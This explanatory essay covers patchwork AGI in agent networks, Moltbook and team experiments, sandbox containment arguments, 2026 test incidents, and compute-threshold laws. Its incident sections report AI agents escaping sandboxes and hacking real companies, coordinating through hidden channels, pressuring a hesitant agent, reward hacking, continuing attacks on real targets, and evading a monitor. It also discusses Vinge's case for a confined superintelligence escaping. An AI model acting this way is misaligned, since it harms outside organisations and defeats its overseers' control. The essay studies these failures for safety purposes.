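*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general ability alone. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using software and online services. The paper calls the result "patchwork AGI". No developer would have decided to create it, and outsiders who test one agent at a time could miss the danger. Any harm would be a case of what Critch and Russell call diffusion of responsibility, like the flash crash of 2010.

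### One report from four companies

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a financial report. Agent A takes the request and divides the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to find trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could produce alone.

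Suppose each agent belongs to a different company. A bank runs A and pays the supplier each time A uses B, C or D. Each supplier sees only the requests for its own service, and the bank sees only the finished report. D's next request might come from a drug company that wants to analyse a clinical trial. As more specialist agents join, agents like A can find help with more kinds of task, until the network as a whole can do nearly everything a person can. None of the companies would have intended this, and perhaps none would notice.

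The agents need a common way to find one another and pass work along. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think that such standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills. Frontier models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses keep buying cheaper specialized ones. The network of agents will stay sparse if connecting them stays expensive, but if connecting them becomes almost free, it may grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

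The change could also be sudden. A network might already contain every skill it needs but lack a good orchestrator, the program that divides tasks and assigns them to agents. A better orchestrator would then immediately make the network more capable. Newer AI systems learned to organise groups of agents themselves. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) admits having expected that people would have to do this as carefully as they build a company.

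But AI systems have also become less specialised. A single agent can now search, read filings and run code, so it could probably write the financial report without help. If one company's agent can do nearly everything, AGI will not first appear in a network. The hypothesis is stronger if agents differ in what they can access. Improving a model doesn't give it a hospital's records, a laboratory's equipment or permission to spend a bank's money, and an agent that needs those things will still have to work with other agents.

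### What would count as evidence

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, give a minimal definition of collective intelligence. Let *f*ᵢ be how well agent *i* does on a problem alone, and *g* how well the group does. The group is collectively intelligent if

*g* > max(*f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₙ)

That is, the network has to beat its best member, not just its average one. Tomašev and colleagues would call a network an AGI only if it did this routinely and in enough different fields. They would watch for groups that complete harder and harder tasks, new partnerships that produce new abilities, and stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They concede that there may be no clear moment when a network becomes an AGI.

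A group also gets more attempts than an individual, so its chance of at least one success grows with its size, even if its members never communicate. The chance of at least one disaster grows with the number of builders for the same reason. A fair comparison of groups and individuals has to correct for the extra attempts.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Some copies worked alone, while others worked in teams of three or five and posted findings, failures and scores to a shared folder. Nobody assigned roles or put one agent in charge. In one game, none of 64 agents working alone finished, but teams of five finished 65% of the time.

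Extra attempts can't explain this. After 64 failures, a single agent's true success rate is unlikely to be above about 4.6%, and at that rate at least one of five separate agents would succeed only 21% of the time. Extra moves can't explain it either, because an agent given the whole team's allowance of moves did far worse than the team. Most of the 25 games were too hard for everyone, but teams of five finished 8.0% of their games overall, a rate that would take 33 separate agents to match.

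The logs from another task, writing a program that packs irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle, show how the agents helped each other. One agent suggested placing each tile where it would touch the most neighbours, but its version was slow and hardly improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first one's message and made it fast enough to use. A third added a bonus for touching the walls. The team scored 0.945, against a previous record of 0.894.

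This is good evidence that a group can do what no member can, but this group was very different from a network of rival companies. The agents were copies of one model with one goal, and they had no reason to hide anything or charge for it. They could also use reliable scores to judge whose idea was better. On a test without such scores, teams of two did no better than two separate agents. Park and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents deferred to a mistaken majority, and *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) makes the broader point that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent. The team's advantage may also be short-lived, because Park and colleagues report that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on ARC-AGI-3.

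### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The largest experiment with agents that belong to different people began with an unofficial developer, the programmer Peter Steinberger. He started OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model a memory and a repeating cycle in which the agent wakes every few hours, looks for something to do, acts and goes dormant again. On 28 January 2026, a discussion site called Moltbook opened only for such agents.

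*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours and were soon publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day. The agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Counts of Moltbook's agents vary widely. The site claimed 1.5 million, but security researchers found its database unprotected and learned that about 17,000 human accounts ran them all, an average of 88 each. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700 were active during the first three weeks. *Superminds Test* reports that the site had more than two million agents by April.

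Ning Li tried to measure how many agents were acting on their own. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, and human prompting should make those intervals less regular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 hours, scores 0.3. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as signs of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to judge, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six themes that made headlines, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

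The method is rough. To check it, Li used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li writes in one passage that the human-influenced agents came back first, as the method predicts, but contradicts this in another by attributing a burst of regular posting after the restart to scheduled agents that resumed before people did. Regular timing also doesn't prove independence, because people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. *When Agents Talk* (2026) therefore compares the agents to programmable personas. In a patchwork AGI as Tomašev and colleagues define it, the network would set the goals, though people might do some narrow jobs. On Moltbook, people largely set the goals and the agents carried them out.

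Li, Li and colleagues tested whether the agents were smarter as a group than individually. They posted 2,158 very hard exam questions under accounts that looked like ordinary agents. The discussions reached the right answer to three of them (0.14%), while Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that powered the agents, got 15.7% right by itself. The discussions scored so low mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments. On the 35 questions that got comments, the discussions were right 8.6% of the time, still less than Claude alone.

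They then made the tasks easier. They posted 103 school arithmetic problems and scattered the necessary facts among the comments, so an agent had to read what others had written. Ninety-three of the posts got no reply. In a third test, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one, and 35 of 50 threads got no reply.

So Moltbook fails the test by a wide margin. But when agents did attempt the arithmetic problems, they were right 11 times out of 12. They could combine other agents' information but mostly didn't, since nothing rewarded them for it. The four agents in the financial report, by contrast, would have a contract and a fee. Moltbook is therefore strong evidence that general ability does not appear just because millions of agents share a website, but it is only weak evidence about how agents would behave if they were paid.

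Companies have since released agents for the general public, including Dots and Muse, which Mollick discusses. The hypothesis depends on how often such agents interact, and user counts don't measure that.

### Whether a million agents are cleverer than one

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Ramez Naam, 2026) argues that large numbers of agents add speed but not much intelligence, meaning the ability to solve harder problems. A million agents can work through a long list of problems quickly, but on the hardest problems, the gain from each additional agent often shrinks fast and may disappear. Forecasts of runaway self-improvement assume far larger gains than experiments have found. Naam also mentions that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

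The philosopher Toby Ord has put a number on the losses. As Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports, Ord estimates that ten times as many agents achieve as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens. In general, *n* agents are worth

*n*^λ

times the tokens of one agent, with λ between about 0.48 and 0.7. If that held for a million agents, they would be worth between 729 and 15,625 times the tokens of one, so at least 98% of their work would be wasted. Ord nevertheless found λ higher than he had hoped, high enough that swarms (large groups of agents on one job) might make an intelligence explosion more likely. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that new technology can raise the limit on how much research people or machines can usefully do in parallel.

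Ord's formula implies that a single agent with five times the resources should beat a team of five, but the team won in the ARC-AGI-3 games where Park and colleagues compared the two. However, they chose those games because communication helped there, and they expect that returns may diminish beyond five agents. Naam is concerned with millions or billions of agents, so both findings could be right.

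According to the introduction to Naam's essay, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and many people credit a large swarm of agents. Davenport (2026), in *It’s the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the number of agents in a recent OpenAI run on a problem at about 10,000. Only a comparison with one agent given the same amount of computing could show whether the number of agents mattered for anything but speed.

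Naam's argument answers only part of the hypothesis. His evidence is about adding more agents to the same problem, whereas Tomašev and colleagues have in mind agents with different abilities. A curve for identical copies can't show how much that variety helps. For example, four agents that can each open a different database might finish a job that needs all four, but a million copies of one of them never would.

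But adding new kinds of agents helps only until the network has one for every kind of work. After that, more agents add only speed, and the diminishing returns that Naam describes apply in full. The network could then do what people can do, which would make it an AGI but not a superintelligence. To go further, it would have to repeatedly make discoveries that none of its agents could make alone, and the best evidence that it could do so comes from a few puzzles with clear scores. Naam says that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change.

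Speed alone could still cause an accident. The trading algorithms in the 2010 flash crash weren't clever, but they did their damage before people could react. The patchwork hypothesis therefore explains more convincingly how companies might lose control of a broad, fast system than how they might produce a superintelligence.

### Markets with a boundary

Tomašev and colleagues would let agents deal with one another in markets whose rules limit what a group of agents can do. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same team, classifies agent markets in two ways. The first is whether a market is deliberately designed or arises spontaneously as people adopt agents. The second is how permeable its boundary with the human economy is, meaning how easily events on one side affect the other.

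| | Nearly sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A market built for safe experiments | A market with controlled points of entry and exit |
| Spontaneous | Agents that find it impractical to trade with people | Agents that simply take part in the human economy |

The paper calls all of these "sandbox economies", although a fully permeable one is not a sandbox in the ordinary sense. It predicts that a spontaneous, permeable market will emerge unless somebody intervenes. Moltbook was an early example. Although the site was built deliberately, nobody designed an economy around it, and its effects immediately spread beyond the site. Ning Li notes that a cryptocurrency linked to the excitement about Moltbook rose 1,800%, and that other researchers found text designed to hijack agents in 2.6% of the content.

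*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a partly sealed market, because agents are worth paying for only if they can affect something outside it. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check code, payments and messages before they took effect. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose if it behaved badly. Small charges on each interaction would discourage floods of messages, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose too fast. Barriers between parts of the market would, for example, stop agents that run code from directly calling agents that hold data. These rules are one of four layers. The others are safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring for clusters that might be turning into an AGI, and outside regulation,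 including insurance and legal liability.

Moltbook had almost none of these rules, so it gives some idea of what they might have changed. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments, nearly all on one day. A firm link between agents and owners would have shown who was responsible. A charge per comment might have done less. At one cent each, the four accounts' 131,399 comments would have cost about $1,300, which a determined spammer might pay.

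Human checking is the hardest part to scale. If 10 million consumer agents each did ten things a day that needed approval, and one person could properly review 500 a day, the market would need 200,000 reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a capable network might overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers. They also expect agents to learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so they propose keeping some limits secret.

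Davenport proposes the simpler remedy of outlawing large swarms, because people can keep track of perhaps ten agents at most. A ban would stop a company from running 10,000 agents on one problem, but it would not prevent a patchwork AGI, because a thousand companies could each run nine agents that trade with all the others.

### Who would run the market, and who would join

Somebody would have to issue identities, hold the bonds and decide when to halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a mixture of public authorities and licensed private firms, such as auditors and insurers, that compete to certify agents. They warn that whoever holds these powers becomes a target for powerful people and for the network itself. Ruan's employer, the NetX Foundation, already proposes to govern agents on its own blockchain with its own digital token, so it would profit from the rules it enforced. *Plural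 AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) calls concentrated power the greatest risk and argues for spreading AI widely, so Naam would probably object to any single operator.

A company has some reasons to join. Customers may pay more for a certified agent, insurers may charge less to cover it, and the other agents in the market may be more trustworthy partners. But safety checks take computing power and time, so a careful agent may lose business to a careless one outside. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certificates will command a high enough price to make up for this, but admit that the costs and risks of a complex task can't always be estimated reliably in advance. A buyer who can't tell whether a certificate is worth the money may not pay for it.

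*Virtual Agent Economies* describes permeability as a collective property that no single actor controls. One bank can keep its agents behind a boundary, but the economy stays permeable if its competitors do not. Unofficial developers have the least reason to keep their agents behind one. OpenClaw spread without being certified by anyone, and a person who runs an open model at home can let it trade wherever other agents will accept it. Banks, shops and cloud companies could refuse to deal with such agents, but each would lose customers to any rival that accepted the agents. The boundary would therefore probably hold only if the law required all of them to keep it.

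## Building and testing AI in a sealed environment

If an AI does something unexpected in a sandbox, its builders may be able to switch it off, find the fault and try again before it affects anything outside. Tomašev and colleagues want partly sealed markets for finished agents, but a sandbox can help earlier, while people are building and testing a system. A sandbox protects the outside world only if it contains the AI and the people who might cause an accident use one.

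### What a sandbox restricts

Sandboxes usually restrict network access. An AI without an internet connection can't break into other computers, copy itself to them or hire people. It also can't look anything up, install software or deal with a customer's bank, so it can't do most of the work people want from agents. Developers therefore make exceptions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some of the company's sandboxes had no internet access but could reach an internal service that supplied software. In July 2026 agents escaped through that service and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

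Sealing also makes some tests less informative. Testers who want to know how well a model can hack need it to work as a real attacker would. OpenAI reports that UK AISI left internet access on in one set of tests so that agents could find their own tools. Irregular, which tests models for several leading developers, also considers internet access necessary for a full test of hacking ability, according to Johnson (2026) in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. A developer who tests only in a sealed environment may underestimate a model and release it with safeguards that are too weak.

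Restricting an AI's outputs limits the harm that its answers can do. At the extreme, the AI can only answer yes or no, and ten such answers are enough to pick one of 1,024 known options but not to describe a new drug. Mathematics is better suited to sealed AI because a computer can check a proof. A computer checked Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to trust Claude. Most valuable outputs can't be checked this way. A program may contain flaws that its users never notice, and running a program from a sealed AI lets some of the AI's work out.

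A developer can also let only a few trained staff talk to the AI, or nobody at all. That protects the public from tricks and threats, but the developer loses paying customers, who would also have reported faults. A large company can use the AI internally in the meantime, but a start-up may run out of money.

The strictest restriction is on what the AI knows. An AI that has never read about people can't easily plan around them. AlphaZero, for example, knew only the rules of its games. But language models learn almost everything from human text, so this restriction would rule them out. It would suit the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, which starts with no knowledge, though its builders would have to keep it from reading the internet. A milder version lets the AI know about the world but tells it that everything it can reach is a simulation. Anthropic did this in tests that went wrong in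 2026.

Despite these drawbacks, a sealed environment gives the developer time to correct faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed that the model was earning rewards without doing its tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy from before the model had learned to do this, and changed the exercises that had taught it. In April the company stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Correcting a model after release is harder, and the developer can't correct copies that people have downloaded.

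Sandbox testing works best if abilities grow gradually, so that a weak system makes a given mistake before a strong one does. If Byrnes is right about a sudden jump, the sandbox has to contain a superintelligence from the start. Competition also limits the time for testing, because open models are only months behind the leading ones.

### Whether anyone could confine a superintelligence

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming, but thought people could confine them and safely examine and use their results. In his 1993 essay, Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which your masters lock you in your home with only a narrow data link to the outside, and they think a million times more slowly than you do. He had little doubt that, over some years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice"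 that would incidentally set you free.

At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes 32 seconds of the masters' time. If they spend ten minutes discussing a suggestion, the prisoner has 19 years to plan the next one.

But the masters also control the computer, and can pause it while they talk so that their ten minutes give the prisoner no extra time to think. The prisoner also needs evidence, and with only one short message a day it may never learn enough about the masters to know which advice would work. Lack of evidence would hardly hinder a language model, though, because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of text about people before its first conversation. And keeping a superintelligence paused most of the time would make it worth much less to its owners.

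Drexler's position is strongest for results that people can check without trusting the machine, such as a formal proof, while Vinge's is strongest for advice, where people have to judge a plan they couldn't have made themselves.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested building advanced AI inside a simulated world and studying it there before letting it out. He noted that a perfect seal would be pointless, because an AI is useful only if it affects us somehow, and even observing it lets information out. Chalmers was also concerned about information getting in. An AI that knows little about the people outside will find it harder to manipulate them, but a clever enough system might infer a good deal from the design of its own world. A developer can therefore reduce the leaks, but can't eliminate them and still learn from the system.

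Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) approached the question mathematically in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. They asked whether some procedure could examine any program and decide, correctly in every case, whether running it would harm people. Their proof that no such procedure exists goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that the procedure exists.
2. Take any program *T* that does no harm itself. Write a new program that runs *T* and, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
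3. The new program is harmful if *T* finishes, and harmless if *T* runs for ever.
4. By examining the new program, the procedure would therefore reveal whether *T* finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

The proof is sound, but the title overstates the result. The theorem rules out a procedure that gives a correct answer for every possible program. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, which is easy for one that adds two numbers and stops. A cautious inspector could approve only the programs it can prove safe, though it would then reject many harmless ones. At present it would reject every large language model, because nobody knows how to prove one safe.

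The theorem is also about predicting what a program will do, whereas a sandbox is meant to make prediction less important. Step 2 assumes that the new program can do harm. On a computer that can't affect anything, no program is harmful, and the inspector can approve them all. Nobody would want that computer, for the reason Chalmers gave. The theorem leaves open how well a sandbox that people would use could contain a program.

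### Models that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, several sandboxes failed to contain models that nobody considered superintelligent. The most serious case occurred at OpenAI while the company was testing how well several models could hack, with its usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI, agents used previously unknown flaws to escape their sandboxes and then broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to their test. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

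Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the breach the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and that staff at several companies petitioned for a way to slow development. OpenAI had disclosed a different escape the day before it admitted its part in the breach. An unreleased model had got out of its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

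Most of the agents in the Hugging Face case were supposed to work alone. They found an unintended way to leave messages for one another and began dividing up the work. They had formed a group that nobody designed, which Tomašev and colleagues had feared might happen between companies. One agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, but it continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part.

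OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating and partly to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident, 93% were among those 198. Agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible. Breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

People missed several chances to intervene. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent was using the messages and that some agents had reached the internet. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't understand what the messages meant, so they repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about a week after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. The company also had software that monitors models' written reasoning,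 but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI paused part of its training, isolated its sandboxes more strictly and extended its monitoring, at what it describes as significant cost. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that agents escaped again in September despite these measures.

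Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used Irregular for some of their hacking tests. Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the test environments had unintended internet access. The models therefore didn't have to break out of a sandbox to get online. The same fault affected some of OpenAI's tests. In at least one exercise, the fictional company that the models had to attack had the same name as a real one.

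After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for such cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in records that the first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

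In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

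Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had told the models that they had no internet access. It revised this explanation in September, and its researchers now think that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Blocking internet access would have prevented the incidents, but the models would still have had both faults.

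Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation to study the faults. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show how often they would do it in the real world. Good behaviour in any sandbox is also uncertain evidence, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one.

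Meta has disclosed less. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models exploited a weakness in an outside company's service and, according to The Information, altered that company's internal systems. Google's case happened earlier but became public later. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google publicly confirmed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

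Google said it had not disclosed the incident sooner because "the model acted appropriately", according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). Gemini had stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and it had reportedly taken nothing. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google does not consider the behaviour misaligned. Stopping was better than continuing, but Gemini had already got into the systems. Google's delay in disclosing the incident also suggests that the public list of incidents is incomplete.

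EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) describes a similar problem at the Chinese developer Moonshot, whose model exceeded the limits of its test because a list of permitted connections was too broad. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report that Parekh quotes in *AI* (2026).

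All these tests make the everyday danger look greater than it is, because the testers told the models to hack and removed safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

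The incidents give Vinge some support. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 had tried to conceal anything. If a model can get past an automated guard without trying, a superintelligence that did try would presumably succeed more often. Human guards are also slow. OpenAI now expects its staff to stop a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. At Vinge's ratio, those 30 minutes would be equivalent to 57 years for the AI.

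### What a small developer could do better or worse

Some well-known laboratories have also been careless, so it is hard to argue that only outsiders are dangerous. The companies had money, security staff and published safety commitments, yet several failed to check that their tests were disconnected from the internet. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, who was surprised that the companies hadn't been watching their tests in real time. She asked what chance everyone else has of containing these models if the frontier companies can't. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

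A small developer can seal off its system more easily than a large company can. A team with sixteen chips in one room can unplug the network cable, while a large company has to seal many machines that share services, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared service. Much of the advice that Anthropic now gives its outside testers is also easy to follow. It tells them to verify before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and to tell the model what it may and may not touch. It also tells them to check that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for a way around it.

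Other precautions require staff. In April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and few start-ups have that many engineers in total.

Rare faults are also harder to find with a small budget, because it pays for fewer test runs. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a team would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. With 1,000 runs, the chance would be only 4%. These figures are rough, because four of the six runs came from the same exercise and the break-ins depended on an open connection. Still, a small team could easily test in good faith, see nothing wrong and conclude that its system was safe.

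Outsiders might not notice a break-in either. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers get the same access to internal systems as employees. A team that nobody knows about would not get this kind of scrutiny.

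The gap in precautions will matter more as the models spread. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of its escaped agents, and people who download an open model won't get the monitoring that OpenAI has since built.

### How many builders would use one

Even an excellent sandbox is useless against a builder who doesn't use it. Suppose that a share *f* of the *n* builders use sandboxes, and that each sandbox stops a share *s* of the disasters that its user would otherwise cause. If the builders' risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

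1 − (1 − *p*)^((1 − *f*)*n*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)*p*]^(*fn*)

With 100 builders and a risk of 1% each, this gives:

| Builders who use a sandbox | Sandbox stops 50% of disasters | Sandbox stops 90% | Sandbox stops all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Half | 53% | 42% | 39% |
| Nine in ten | 42% | 17% | 10% |
| All | 39% | 10% | 0% |

The expected number of disasters, *np*(1 − *fs*), depends equally on the share of builders who use sandboxes and the share of disasters those sandboxes stop. If half the builders use sandboxes that stop 90% of disasters, improving the sandboxes to stop 99% lowers the chance of disaster only from 42% to 40%. Getting nine in ten builders to use the existing sandboxes lowers it to 17%. If those sandboxes were perfect, the chance would still be about 10%, all of it from the ten builders who don't use them.

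The ten builders who don't use sandboxes are probably more careless than average. Suppose each of them has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and each of the other ninety has about a 0.56% chance, which keeps the average at 1%. If the ninety use sandboxes that stop 90% of disasters, the chance of at least one disaster is 43%, compared with 17% if all hundred builders were equally risky. Efforts to raise adoption should concentrate on careless builders, who are also the hardest to persuade.

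Sandboxing agents by default might reach some unofficial developers, because many people who build agents start with somebody else's software. If that software ran every agent in a sandbox until the owner switched the sandbox off, it would protect people who had never thought about the danger, which makes it a good remedy for accidents in particular. But people use programs such as OpenClaw because the agents can act in the outside world, so many owners would switch the sandbox off.

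A flaw in a shared tool can also affect everyone who uses it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes how one start-up, Irregular, was involved when models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations. But Irregular could then fix the fault for all its customers. If a hundred small teams each built their own sandbox, they would probably make more mistakes in total, and nobody could correct all of those mistakes at once.

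Suppliers can make sandboxes a condition of doing business. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to its rules, which by default require hacking tests to run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. Testers have a strong reason to agree because they can't get the model anywhere else. Cloud companies could put similar terms in their contracts and rent out chips with a sandbox already set up. As with the boundary around an agent market, this would probably work only if all the large providers did it. Such terms would not affect a team that owns its chips and downloads its models.

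Legal liability gives developers a reason to pay for safety, but a weak one if they have little to lose. A company worth $2 million might build an AI that has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company can't lose more than it has, so the risk costs its owners only $20,000 on average. A $50,000 sandbox would be a bad investment for them. If a disaster left no working courts, the owners would pay no damages.

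Compulsory insurance would make the company bear the rest of the cost. An insurer that had to cover the full $10 billion would charge at least $100 million, or about $10 million if the company used a sandbox that stopped 90% of disasters. The company couldn't afford either, so it would have to build something less dangerous. But somebody has to estimate the risk first. A team that believes it is making an ordinary product will ask for ordinary cover, and a hidden project won't buy insurance at all.

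Customers, like insurers, may push developers to improve security. Patrick Moorhead, a business technology analyst, told Fortune that companies were giving security more weight when choosing AI suppliers after the incidents. This pressure affects developers with corporate customers, but not hobbyists or academic groups.

Governments could require sandboxes. A letter about Meta's case from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose what happens in tests of frontier models. But the Trump administration was discussing a voluntary scheme with AI companies in August 2026, and Reuters reports that it would not cover open-weight models, which unofficial developers can get most easily.

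## Laws and a draft treaty based on computing power

Because a model can't be tested before it exists, several laws rely on something its developer can estimate in advance, which is how much computing the training will take. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, measured in FLOP, above which a developer has extra duties. A threshold covers accidental superintelligence better than a rule about superintelligence projects would, because a team can estimate its computing even if it doesn't realize what it is building.

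### Whom the present laws reach

The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose under the AI Act if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text, speech, images or video. Its developer must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the legal text, puts the second threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that, the law presumes a model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

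California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor and legislature agreed on in December 2025 is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

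These rules barely affect a hobbyist with sixteen H100s. At 40% of full speed, the chips would pass 10²³ FLOP after about six months of continuous training. The basic EU duties would then apply only if the hobbyist put the model on the European market, and releasing it under a free licence would remove most of the paperwork. The same chips would need about 50 years to reach the EU's higher threshold and 500 years to reach California's.

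In the EU, a start-up that alters an open model takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For DeepSeek's V4, a third is about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or sixteen years' work for sixteen H100s. If the start-up can't estimate the original figure and the model counts as a systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. All of the post-training for DeepSeek's V3 took less than 0.2% of the model's total chip-hours, so a start-up could train away a model's refusals and stay far below the limit. A start-up that did exceed the limit would have to document only its own changes.

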